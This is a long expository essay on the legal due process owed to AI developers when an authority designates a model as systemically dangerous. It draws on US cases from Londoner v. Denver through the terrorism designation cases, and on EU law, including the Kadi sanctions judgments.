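# Due process for designating an AI model as systemically dangerous

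## What a designation is and what due process demands of it

A designation is an official decision that a named company, person or product belongs to a regulated or banned class. Governments have designated terrorist organisations, financial firms whose failure could bring down others, large online platforms, and suppliers that a defence ministry distrusts. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can also designate an individual general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk, which gives its provider extra safety duties. Due process is the body of law that governs how an authority may reach such a decision and how a court reviews it.

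A legislature can also regulate dangerous AI models without designating any of them. A statute might impose safety duties on every model trained with more than a stated amount of computation. This is an automatic threshold, a numerical test that places a model in a class without an individual decision, and a developer can tell from its own records whether the duties apply. An authority might instead declare that a named model could help users build biological weapons and must therefore meet the same duties. The burden on the developer may be identical, but the declaration depends on a finding about one model, and that finding may be wrong.

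### General rules and particular findings

The U.S. Supreme Court drew this line in two disputes over property taxes in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged the cost of paving a street to the owners of the adjoining lots. The board of public works divided the bill among the lots, and the city clerk published a notice that the council would hear written objections filed within thirty days. The owners filed a long list of objections, but the council held a special session without telling them and confirmed the charges.

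The Court accepted that the city could decide to pave the street without hearing anyone, but it required the city to give each owner a chance to be heard before fixing his share of the cost. Colorado law kept these objections out of the courts, so the owners could raise them only before the council. The chance to file written objections was not enough, because an owner had to be able to support them "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal". The Court held the charges void.

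Seven years later the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), reached the opposite result on a broader measure. Two state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by forty per cent, and a company that owned real estate there complained that it had not been given a hearing first. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in the paving case, wrote the opinion. He said that legislatures pass general statutes that sometimes ruin people without giving them a hearing, and that those people are protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He distinguished the paving case because it had concerned a small number of owners who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

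By this reasoning, a developer has no constitutional right to a personal hearing before Congress enacts a computation threshold, but has a strong claim to one before an agency names its model. A threshold high enough to catch only three or four companies is a harder case, because Holmes relied on both the number of people affected and the grounds on which they were affected. The grounds seem the better guide, since a numerical rule involves no judgment about any particular company, but the opinion does not settle the point. Even with an automatic threshold, a developer may dispute whether its model crossed it. Holmes conceded that the forty per cent increase could be unjust to an owner whose property was already assessed at full value, but answered that such an owner could have protested through the ordinary tax appeals. A threshold law for AI models would need a comparable way to contest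 the measurement.

### When a company has an interest that due process protects

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to deprive any "person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. An AI model has no rights under either amendment, but the company behind it does, because corporations count as persons. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, confirmed that corporations have this status in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Hesai makes laser sensors for vehicles, and the Pentagon had put the company on a public list of "Chinese military companies".

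A company must first show that the government has taken something the Due Process Clause protects. Under the "stigma-plus" test, it must show harm to its reputation and something more. The test goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief had posted a notice in a town's liquor stores forbidding the sale of alcohol to a woman it named. The notice disgraced her and also took away her legal right to buy alcohol, which other residents still had.

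A company can establish the "plus" in two ways. It can show that the government has taken away a benefit it has a legal right to, such as the right to compete for public contracts on the same terms as everyone else. Or it can show a stigma so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its line of business.

Two rulings of August 2026, issued four days apart and written by the same judge, show how much the choice matters. Federal law bars every company on the Pentagon's list from certain contracts and grants. Hesai relied on that exclusion and won, without having to name any contract it had hoped to get. The drone maker DJI was on the same list, but in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) the D.C. Circuit considered only the claim DJI had argued, which was that the label had broadly shut it out of its trade. DJI had lost some large customers but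 was still the market leader, and the claim failed. The court contrasted DJI with a dairy company in an earlier case. The dairy company had relied almost entirely on government contracts, and an official finding of dishonesty had in effect put it out of business.

For an AI developer, the legal consequences of a designation therefore matter more than the wording of the label. A designation that bars a model from government use fits the Hesai ruling closely. One that imposes audits or a delay before release takes away a freedom that competitors keep. This also looks like a change of legal status, although neither ruling concerned such duties. A public warning with no legal consequences would be the hardest to challenge, because the developer would have to prove that the warning had nearly put it out of business, and DJI could not prove such harm.

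### How much process is due

Once a protected interest is at stake, US courts usually decide what procedure the government owes by using the method from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. A state agency wrote to tell a disabled worker named Eldridge that it had tentatively concluded he had recovered. It gave its reasons and invited further evidence. Eldridge disputed one point by letter, and his benefits ended. He sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing with witnesses beforehand, as the Court had required for welfare recipients in 1970.

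The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

On the private interest, the Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so a worker who lost them was likely to be in less need than a welfare recipient, and would receive back payments if he won. The risk of error seemed modest because the decision turned mostly on reports by medical specialists, which can be conveyed well in writing, and the worker's representative could read the whole file. Hearings on demand would also cost money, as would paying benefits to ineligible people while they waited. The Court ruled against Eldridge. Justice William Brennan dissented, calling the claim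 of limited hardship speculative and noting that the Eldridge home had been foreclosed on and that the family had to sleep in one bed after creditors took the furniture.

At minimum, due process still required "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it". This right to be heard ordinarily applies before the decision becomes final, but a court may allow a later hearing where the government shows a real need for speed.

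The method gives no single answer for AI models. A duty to file a yearly report is a small burden and a ban on release is a very large one, so an exchange of letters might be enough before imposing the first, while the second might call for much more, even on the same evidence. The risk of error is harder to estimate. The Supreme Court judged it over "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", in a programme that paid about 3.7 million people. An authority that designates models may decide only a few cases a year, each different from the last. The Court's confidence in a written procedure also depended on medical reports that it regarded as routine, standard and unbiased. Test results for an AI model are just as easy to submit in writing, but that helps only as far as the tests are reliable.

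### How US courts review the decision

A company that loses at its hearing can usually challenge the decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The judges review the authority's decision rather than deciding afresh whether the company is dangerous. They normally look only at the administrative record, meaning the documents the authority had when it decided, and they apply different standards to its reasoning, its factual findings and its reading of the law.

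Courts review the reasoning behind a designation under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California restated the established test in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case brought by the AI company Anthropic. An agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it or is too implausible to be attributed to expertise or a difference of view.

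Findings of fact need substantial evidence, which means "such relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate". The D.C. Circuit describes this bar as not high, and in the DJI case a news article met it. The article listed the subsidies and tax breaks that come with a certain Chinese government recognition. DJI had the recognition, so the court allowed the Pentagon to infer that DJI was receiving the money. Courts are stricter about where the reasons come from, and may uphold a finding only on grounds that the agency itself gave. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, leaving only the heading, and the trial judge had pieced together a justification from other parts of the file. The appeals court reversed on that point and sent it back. An authority that designates a model on good evidence but writes a poor statement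 of reasons risks the same result.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves. The decision overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible, even if they would have read the text differently. Judges may still consider the agency's view, particularly if it dates from the statute's enactment and has stayed consistent, but it does not bind them. They continue to review an agency's fact-finding and policy choices deferentially.

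If a US statute applied to models posing "systemic risk" without defining the term, a court would decide what it means and would defer to the agency only on whether a particular model fits that meaning. Congress can change this by expressly leaving the definition to the agency. The U.S. Supreme Court has noted that some statutes do this, including one that requires nuclear operators to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it by regulation. Under such a statute, the court checks that the agency stayed within the limits of the delegation and reasoned properly.

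### The European counterparts

EU law sets out in one text much of what American judges have worked out case by case. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *Article 41*, gives every person the right to be heard before an EU body takes an "individual measure" that would adversely affect them. The word "individual" limits this right in roughly the same way as the two Denver cases. The article also gives people access to their own files, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy, and requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions.

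In *Lisa Ballmann v European Data Protection Board* (2025), the General Court of the European Union treated access to the file and the right to be heard as two separate rights, according to *General Court of the European Union*, a summary by the advisory firm Grant Thornton. Ballmann had complained about a social network and wanted to see the file behind the Board's decision. The Board disputed that the decision could affect her adversely. If the rights are separate, offering a hearing would not by itself justify withholding the file.

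Article 47 of the Charter guarantees an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal. The main way to challenge a Commission decision is an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The company to which the decision is addressed has two months from notification to bring the action, plus ten days for distance under the courts' procedural rules. The decision stays in force during the action unless the court suspends it. A company that misses the deadline can rarely challenge the decision afterwards, even if the evidence for it was weak.

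EU judges interpret the law for themselves but review the Commission's complex technical or economic assessments for manifest error. In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that even under this test judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant data, and can support the conclusion. The American and European approaches have been closer since *Loper Bright*, with courts in both systems interpreting the law independently and showing restraint on technical findings.

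### Durability and accuracy

A designation is durable if the courts leave it in force, and accurate if the model poses the danger. A designation can be durable without being accurate, or the reverse. The rules described so far affect durability more directly than accuracy.

A court can overturn a correct finding because the procedure behind it was faulty. In the paving case, the Supreme Court voided the charges without considering whether they were too high. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit found a breach of due process and did not review the evidence, so its ruling leaves open whether Hesai belongs on the list. The designation remained in force, however, because the court ordered remand without vacatur, which means it sent the decision back to the authority to be redone but did not cancel it.

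A designation can also be wrong even though the procedure was fair and a court upheld it. A court that asks only for substantial evidence will uphold findings it would not have made itself. In *Mathews*, the parties gave the U.S. Supreme Court reversal rates for benefit decisions that ranged from 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3 per cent overall. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at every stage, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time. Reversals of AI designations will be much rarer and just as hard to interpret.

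Good procedure helps accuracy when the authority has misunderstood something that the company can explain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found such a mistake about Anthropic's technology, although an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another statute a month later. But procedure mainly helps correct false designations, because a developer will sue if its model is wrongly designated and has no reason to sue if the authority overlooks a model that is dangerous. A designated rival cannot easily challenge the omission either. When DJI complained that the Pentagon had left out Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same Chinese recognition, the D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. Since developers' lawsuits are unlikely to reveal the dangerous models an authority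 has overlooked, an authority that wants to find them will have to look for them itself.

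## US terrorism and foreign investment cases, 2001 to 2014: notice and a chance to answer

The *Mathews* balancing test is harder to apply to terrorism designations than to disability benefits, because the government has an unusually strong interest in acting, much of its evidence is secret, and its decision can shut an organisation down. Federal courts nevertheless worked out a minimum procedure from 2001 onwards. The authority must give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the affected party answer. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit applied the same minimum to a presidential order that a company sell its wind farms.

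### How the State Department designated groups before 2001

The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 lets the Secretary of State designate a group as a "foreign terrorist organization" after finding that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorist activity, and that this activity threatens US nationals or national security. The Treasury can then require US banks to freeze the group's funds. The group's foreign members may not enter the country, and anyone who knowingly gives it money or other support commits a crime.

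Under the original procedure, the Secretary compiled the administrative record without telling the group. The Act required her to notify certain members of Congress but not the group. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (1999), Judge Randolph of the D.C. Circuit observed that the record might contain little besides press stories, internet material and third-hand accounts. The group had thirty days to go to court after the designation appeared in the Federal Register. The judges reviewed only the Secretary's record, and the government could show them the classified parts in private. The group therefore had no right to add to the record at any stage. The Act also aimed to stop people prosecuted for supporting a designated group from arguing in their defence that the designation was invalid.

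The 1999 case concerned the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, which fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka. Appeal judges usually begin by setting out the facts, but Judge Randolph warned that the material he was about to recite "may or may not be facts". The court regarded whether the groups threatened national security as a political judgement that it could not review. It asked only whether the Secretary had enough information, on the face of things, to find that the groups were foreign and engaged in terrorism, and it upheld the designation of the People's Mojahedin. The groups' constitutional argument failed because a foreign entity without property or presence in the United States has no rights under the Due Process Clause, and neither group had shown that it had either.

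### The 2001 ruling on notice

In October 1999 the Secretary of State designated the People's Mojahedin again and added the National Council of Resistance of Iran, after concluding that they were the same organisation. The Council had an office in the National Press Building in Washington and claimed an interest in a small bank account. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Sentelle, had to answer the constitutional question it had avoided earlier.

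The court held that the designation complied with the statute. The record, including its classified part, adequately supported the finding that the Council was an alias of the People's Mojahedin. The Act did not mention aliases, but the judges thought it implied a power to designate them, since a group could otherwise escape designation by changing its name. The Council objected that the State Department had not treated it as an alias in 1997, but the court answered that the Secretary had a different record in front of her in 1999.

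The alias finding undercut the government's argument that the People's Mojahedin had no presence in the United States. If the two groups were one, the Council's office and bank account were also the People's Mojahedin's. The threat to the bank account was enough for the Fifth Amendment to apply, so the court did not need to decide whether the bans on entry and on outside support also affected protected interests.

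Sentelle criticised the government for confusing what process it owed with when it owed it. The need for secrecy could justify withholding classified documents, but it did not explain why the Secretary could not tell the groups in advance that she was considering a designation. The government also argued that the risk of error was low because the Secretary had to consult the Attorney General and the Treasury and notify congressional leaders. The court replied that telling other officials did not replace telling the party that could lose its property.

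From then on, once the Secretary had tentatively decided to designate a group with constitutional rights, she had to notify it and disclose the unclassified material she planned to rely on. The group could then respond with evidence, at least in writing. She did not have to reveal classified material or hold anything like a trial. She could also postpone the notice until after the designation if she showed the court that earlier notice would harm security or foreign policy in that case. She had not tried to show this here, and it would have been difficult because the government had first designated the group two years earlier.

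The judges conceded that strictly applying their own principles could require them to revoke the designations. They left both designations in force because of the government's security concerns and because they would expire that October. After the remand, the Secretary considered the groups' responses and designated the People's Mojahedin again. The D.C. Circuit (2003) upheld that decision and found that it fully complied with the Constitution.

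### Evidence that arrived too late

Congress removed the two-year expiry in 2004, so a designated group now had to petition for revocation and show that its circumstances had changed. The Secretary had 180 days to decide. The People's Mojahedin petitioned in July 2008. It said it had renounced violence in 2001 and handed its weapons to US forces in Iraq in 2003, and pointed out that Britain had removed it from its own terrorism list. Secretary Condoleezza Rice refused the petition in January 2009 but recommended that the State Department look at the case again within two years.

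The group saw the unclassified evidence only after she had decided. During the lawsuit, the government declassified more material, some of it on the day the group's opening brief was due. The new material included an allegation that the group had trained women in Iraq to carry out suicide attacks. The group called such allegations implausible, but it could make that argument only to judges, who were not responsible for deciding whether the allegations were true.

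In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that the State Department had breached the 2001 rule by not showing the group the unclassified evidence before deciding. The department argued that it had met the group's representatives and accepted their evidence, but the court answered that the group could not rebut a file it had not seen. The department also argued that any error was harmless because the key evidence was classified and it could not have shared it. But it had admitted that the Secretary relied on the record as a whole. The court refused to assume that a good answer to the unclassified evidence could not have changed her mind, and thought it might also have changed how she read the classified evidence.

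The D.C. Circuit also could not tell how the Secretary had reached her conclusion. One report described possible plans to attack the international zone in Baghdad but included a caveat that its ultimate sources were unknown, and she had not indicated whether she believed such reports. She also cited an indictment for fraudulent fundraising without explaining whether the fraud showed terrorist activity, or the capability or intent to engage in it. The court told her to identify the sources she found credible and explain which part of the statutory test the information supported. An authority that designates an AI model would likewise have to explain which test results it relied on and which element of the legal definition each one supports.

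The court again left the designation in force, but this time the remand stalled. The department sent the group ten more documents in May 2011 and two in September, then stopped communicating. The group said all of the documents duplicated material already in the file. In February 2012 it asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order compelling an official to perform a duty. By the time of *In re People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2012), the Secretary had spent about 600 days on a decision for which Congress allowed 180.

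The government defended the delay by citing the Secretary's many urgent duties. The D.C. Circuit replied that Congress had known about those duties when it set the time limit. The court was more troubled that she had not acted on its earlier ruling, and that the delay kept the designation in force while giving the group no decision to challenge. It declined to revoke the designation immediately, again on security grounds, but said it would set it aside if she did not grant or refuse the petition within four months. The State Department removed the group from the list on 28 September 2012, three days before the deadline. The group had argued only that its circumstances had changed, so its removal does not show that the earlier designations were wrong. The delay shows how long a group can stay designated after winning in court if the court sets no deadline for the new decision.

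### Asset freezes without reasons

The Treasury has a separate power to designate terrorists and their supporters under an executive order that President George W. Bush issued in September 2001. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can freeze all of an organisation's property and make it illegal to deal with the organisation. The Patriot Act, passed a month later, also lets OFAC freeze property while it investigates. Such a freeze is an interim measure, a temporary restriction that an authority imposes before completing the full procedure. However, it has the same practical effect as a designation and no fixed end.

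According to *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009), a decision of the Northern District of Ohio, a federal trial court, OFAC froze about one million dollars belonging to KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, in February 2006 on suspicion that it supported Hamas. The interim freeze lasted for years. OFAC did not answer a letter from the charity's lawyer in April 2006 or its request for the administrative record that November. In May 2007 OFAC told KindHearts that it had provisionally decided to designate the charity, and enclosed 35 unclassified documents and a three-page summary of the classified evidence, but it did not explain the specific charges.

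KindHearts had to guess at OFAC's case against it in a 28-page reply with 1,369 pages of evidence, which OFAC later said it had misplaced. OFAC agreed to review the classified material for release but reported no progress for over a year. After KindHearts sued, the government said it could finish the review within thirty days. OFAC also refused for more than two years to let the charity pay its lawyers out of the frozen money.

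The judge held that OFAC had given inadequate notice and no meaningful chance to respond, and had acted arbitrarily in restricting the legal fees. The judge also held that OFAC had breached the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable seizures, by freezing the money without a warrant. At the remedies stage in 2010, the Northern District of Ohio judge decided to examine whether the government had had probable cause for the freeze, meaning enough evidence to justify a warrant, instead of simply ordering OFAC to return the money.

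The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, reached similar conclusions in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury* (2012). OFAC had frozen the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon in February 2004 and designated it that September. During the investigation, the only item OFAC specifically requested was a copy of a Koran that the charity had distributed to prisoners and others. The charity wrongly guessed that the Korans were part of the problem, but correctly guessed that OFAC was worried about a donation of more than $150,000 it had sent to a related charity in Saudi Arabia for use in Chechnya.

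In 2008 OFAC renewed the charity's designation for three reasons: one designated man owned or controlled it, another did too, and it supported terrorists as a branch of the Saudi organisation. In four years OFAC had disclosed only the third reason, in a press release seven months after the freeze. The court held that due process required a timely written statement of the reasons for the investigation, unless national security prevented it. One of the two men, Soliman Al-Buthe, sat on the charity's board and said he would have resigned had he known that his status was tainting the charity. The court noted that he still had not resigned after learning this in 2008. But an organisation that knows the reason for its designation can sometimes remove it, and an AI developer might do so by adding a safeguard or restricting access to a dangerous capability.

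### Summaries and cleared lawyers

Al Haramain also objected to OFAC's use of closed evidence, meaning classified material that the charity could not see. The Ninth Circuit rejected its broadest argument, that OFAC must either disclose such material or do without it, but agreed that OFAC had to take reasonable steps to reduce the unfairness. Judge Graber suggested that OFAC could write an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the documents under a court order. The second option is a form of restricted disclosure, which means showing confidential material only to named outsiders bound to secrecy.

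The subject of the evidence may itself be secret, which rules out a useful summary, and the government may have good reason to keep some documents even from a cleared lawyer. But OFAC had not argued that providing a summary or giving a cleared lawyer access would endanger security. It said the work would overwhelm it because it designates so many people. The court found little practical basis for this worry, since most of those people were foreigners who probably had no due process rights, and very few seemed to respond to OFAC at all. The court also noted that OFAC had produced a three-page summary for KindHearts. An authority that designates a handful of AI models a year would have an even weaker argument about workload.

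According to the Ninth Circuit, the Northern District of Ohio's 2010 order required the government to declassify or summarise its evidence quickly and, if that was impossible or insufficient, to let KindHearts' lawyer see it under a protective order. The Ninth Circuit preferred to decide case by case.

### Why Al Haramain still lost

The Ninth Circuit found two breaches of due process but held that both were harmless and left the designation in place. The charity had to show that a proper procedure could, and plausibly would, have led to a different outcome. The court had already rejected one of OFAC's three reasons, because there was no evidence that the man concerned had been involved with the charity after resigning in March 2003. But the judges were confident that the charity could not have overcome the finding that it supported terrorists as a branch of the Saudi organisation. The charity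 had known about the concern over the Chechen donation and had answered it at length, and it could not change who had founded it.

This test is hard to meet for anyone designated on closed evidence. The judges relied partly on classified documents when they decided that better access would have made no difference, so the charity had to show that its answer to material it had not read would have mattered. The D.C. Circuit had been more generous in 2010, when it refused to presume that the People's Mojahedin had nothing useful to say. The same court had excused a similar breach in 2006, in a case about the group Kahane Chai, but there the government had corrected the breach by letting the group inspect and add to the record and then making a new decision.

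An authority designating AI models should not count on the Ninth Circuit's leniency. The findings about Al Haramain's founders and bank transfers concerned historical facts, whereas a finding about a model may depend on how someone ran a test or whether the tested version had its usual safeguards. A developer can often correct errors on such points, so it is more plausible that a hearing would have changed the result.

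The charity won on the Fourth Amendment because OFAC had not obtained a warrant. The court confined that holding to the first designation of a US organisation and left the remedy to the trial judge. In June 2012 the Department of Justice told the Speaker of the House that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the case, so the justices never considered whether the Constitution requires summaries or lawyers with security clearances.

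### Delisting by the Treasury

Delisting is the removal of a designation by the authority that made it. Under the Treasury regulation that Graber described, a designated person can argue either that the designation was wrong or that the circumstances behind it no longer apply. OFAC reviews the submission and may ask for more information. It can refuse to meet the person, but it must give a written decision.

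The regulation sets no deadline for deciding a request for reconsideration. Al Haramain filed its request in early 2005 and repeatedly asked for an answer. OFAC next acted in November 2007, three months after the charity sued, and decided in February 2008. The State Department also delayed, despite a 180-day limit, but the D.C. Circuit could use that limit to find the delay unreasonable. Counting successful petitions would not measure how often OFAC makes mistakes, because the same procedure covers both people who were wrongly designated and people who have since changed their conduct.

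### The same minimum for a company buying wind farms

The D.C. Circuit extended these rules beyond terrorism cases in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. Ralls had not first asked for clearance from the Committee, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. The Committee ordered Ralls to stop work, and in September 2012 President Barack Obama ordered it to sell the projects.

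Ralls had answered the Committee's questions and presented its case to officials, but nobody had shown it the evidence against the purchase. The court held that Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The government argued that Ralls had taken the risk by buying without clearance. The court disagreed because the company had acquired full property rights under state law when the sale closed, and the federal government could not take them without due process. A statute barred judges from reviewing the President's decision, but the court read the bar as covering the substance of the decision and not the procedure.

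Ralls resembles an AI developer more than a suspected terrorist group does. It was an ordinary business with a valuable asset, and the President acted on a prediction about what its owners might do. An agency would find it hard to avoid the ruling by arguing that the earlier cases depended on how severe a terrorism label is.

### Deference, speed and secrecy

Deference to the government helped it much more on questions of fact than on questions of procedure. The Ninth Circuit called its review "extremely deferential" and conceded that the unclassified evidence against Al Haramain was not overwhelming. The D.C. Circuit explained in 2010 that it trusted the Secretary's fact-finding on the understanding that she had given the group a fair chance to respond.

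The best argument for acting before giving notice was asset flight, the danger that an organisation will move its money once it learns of a coming freeze. Al Haramain did not contest this argument, and the Ninth Circuit said that the danger almost certainly justified freezing first. But the danger ends once OFAC has frozen the money, so it cannot justify months of silence about the reasons. The government also has to show urgency in the particular case. The Ohio judge found that it had not done so for KindHearts, and in August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no urgency that excused denying Anthropic prior process.

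For AI models, the nearest equivalent to asset flight is the risk that a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before a ban takes effect. Because nobody could reliably recall the copies, this risk would be a strong reason for a short interim measure. The reason would be weak if the public had already downloaded the model, or if the developer ran it only on its own servers and had agreed not to release it.

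The courts let the government withhold classified documents, but not unclassified material. It is less certain how far the government can rely on what it withholds. The D.C. Circuit noted in 2010 that it had never decided whether a terrorism designation would satisfy due process if it depended critically on classified evidence, because the unclassified record had been enough in each earlier case under the 1996 Act. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed in a separate opinion, reading the precedents as already allowing such a designation. She would have upheld the Secretary's refusal on the classified record alone if she had been sure that the Secretary relied on it. The question matters for AI because the most worrying test results, such as a model giving detailed help with a biological weapon, are the ones a government is most likely to classify.

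## UN and EU sanctions lists, 2001 to the present: the Kadi cases and the Ombudsperson

In the American terrorism cases, the officials who made a designation had seen the evidence, even if they refused to show it. During the same years, the European Union froze people's assets because a United Nations committee had named them, often with no evidence of its own. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, fought this practice in the EU courts for more than eleven years. His two victories led to the test EU judges now use for individual sanctions, whether the decision has a "sufficiently solid factual basis".

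### A freeze without reasons

The UN Security Council requires all member states to freeze the assets of people whom its Sanctions Committee lists as associates of al-Qaeda. All fifteen Council members sit on the Committee, whose list in 2001 also covered associates of the Taliban. On 12 October 2001 the US Treasury's OFAC designated Yassin Abdullah Kadi as a terrorist. The Committee listed him on 17 October at the United States' request, and two days later the European Commission added him to the EU's list. Banks and businesses across the EU then had to freeze whatever they held for him, though nobody had told him what he was accused of doing.

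He sued that December. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed his case in 2005. It reasoned that the Security Council had left the EU no choice, so judging the EU's regulation would amount to judging the Security Council. It checked only for breaches of *jus cogens*, the small set of international rules that no state may set aside, and found none.

### Kadi I: why the UN's decision did not shield the EU's

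The European Court of Justice reversed that ruling in *ECJ Decision in Kadi* (2008). The judges said they were reviewing an EU regulation, and that annulling it would not affect the UN resolution's authority in international law. The UN Charter lets each member carry out resolutions through its own legal system, and the EU's requires every measure to respect fundamental rights. Even if the Charter ranked above ordinary EU legislation, it would still rank below those rights.

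The Commission argued more modestly that EU courts should not intervene as long as the UN gave listed people an acceptable way to be heard. The Court examined the UN's removal procedure and called it essentially diplomatic. The Committee decided by consensus, so any member could block a removal. Only the government of the petitioner's country could comment on the request. The Committee did not have to disclose its reasons or evidence to the petitioner, or explain a refusal.

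The Court then found three breaches. The EU had denied Kadi the right to be heard, because it never told him the evidence against him. It had also denied him an effective remedy, because the judges had not seen the evidence either. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had given them none and maintained that courts could not examine it. Finally, the freeze had unjustifiably restricted his right to property. The Court thought that freezing a terrorism suspect's assets could be proportionate, particularly since the rules allowed exceptions for food, rent and medical care, but only if the suspect had a chance to put his case.

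In the Kadi cases, the judges accepted that the EU could freeze assets without warning, because a freeze depends on surprise. The authority may give its reasons when it first lists someone or as soon as possible afterwards. This rule gives the authority more leeway than the D.C. Circuit's 2001 rule, which made the government justify late notice case by case. The EU exception would be hard to extend to a designation that only required an AI developer to commission audits, because the developer could not avoid the audits by learning of the duty early.

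The Court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi and a second claimant, the Al Barakaat foundation, but kept it in force against them for up to three months. Immediate annulment would have let them move their money before the EU could adopt a new freeze. The judges also noted that although the procedure was faulty, the freeze might still prove justified on the merits. Unlike the D.C. Circuit's 2010 remand in the People's Mojahedin case, the order set a deadline, so the freeze would end if the EU did nothing.

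### The second listing

The EU acted within the three months. On 22 October 2008 the Commission sent Kadi a summary of reasons that the Sanctions Committee had just released, and gave him until 10 November to comment. He replied with documents showing that Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had decided not to pursue criminal investigations against him. He also asked for the evidence behind the summary, but the Commission could not provide it because it had only the summary. On 28 November the Commission listed him again, backdating the listing to May 2002.

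Kadi sued again and won in the General Court in 2010. The Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom appealed, with the support of thirteen other member states. By the final judgment in July 2013, both the UN and the EU had removed him from their lists. The case still mattered to him because annulment erases a measure retroactively, and the Court recognised that this can help restore a person's reputation.

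### Kadi II: what the authority has to show

In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority that wants to keep someone on the list must disclose the evidence it relies on, at least the Committee's summary of reasons. It must let the person answer before it decides, since surprise is no longer necessary for a renewal. It must then examine carefully and impartially whether the reasons are well founded in light of that answer. This may mean asking the Committee, and through it the country that proposed the name, for more information. The statement of reasons does not have to answer every comment, but it must be individual, specific and concrete.

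If the listed person sues, the judges check the authority's legal power, its procedure and whether its reasons are detailed enough. They must also verify the allegations, not just decide whether they would justify the listing if true. The authority bears the burden of proof because the person should not have to prove a negative. It can choose which evidence to produce, but that evidence must support its reasons. If it produces none, the judges decide on the material they have and disregard any reason they cannot confirm.

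A listing stands if at least one of the reasons for it is specific, substantiated and serious enough to justify it, even if every other reason fails. The Court justified this rule by the preventive purpose of the sanctions. Under this rule, an authority risks little by adding weak allegations to a strong one, although the listed person must spend time and money answering them all.

*The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), a post on the sanctions-law blog European Sanctions, observed that EU courts already expected the institutions to assess the evidence for themselves when the EU imposed its own sanctions on Iran, but that the same demand might be more controversial for names that came from the UN. It is also harder to meet in practice, because the EU cannot force another government to hand over its intelligence. The Court of Justice therefore corrected the General Court on one point, holding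 that the Commission had not breached Kadi's rights merely by failing to disclose evidence it did not have. But the Commission still had to prove its case without that evidence, and it could not. A regulator that designated an AI model because a foreign security agency had called it dangerous would likewise have to prove its case without any evidence the agency withheld.

### The five allegations against Kadi

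Only one of the five allegations in the Committee's summary was too vague to consider. This was the allegation that Kadi's Albanian companies had passed money to extremists or employed them, which did not include the names of the companies or the extremists, or any dates.

According to the summary, Kadi had also helped to found and run the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity that had operated under al-Qaeda's predecessor and joined al-Qaeda in 2001. Kadi agreed that he was a founding trustee but denied any link to terrorism, and supplied documents to show that the charity had ceased operations by 1998. The Commission answered that the charity could have joined al-Qaeda while inactive, since it still existed as a legal entity. The allegation failed because the Commission offered no evidence that the charity had joined.

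Two more allegations failed for lack of evidence. One relied on a militant leader's supposed statement in 1995 that the foundation had supported fighters in Bosnia, but the Commission had no evidence that the statement was accurate. The other concerned a Bosnian bank in which Kadi was a major shareholder, and where people "may have" planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. The General Court had found this wording too vague. The Court of Justice disagreed, because a listing can be based on suspicion if the authority can show that the suspicion is justified. But the Commission produced no evidence that the planning took place, and Kadi produced auditors' reports that gave no sign the bank had financed terrorism.

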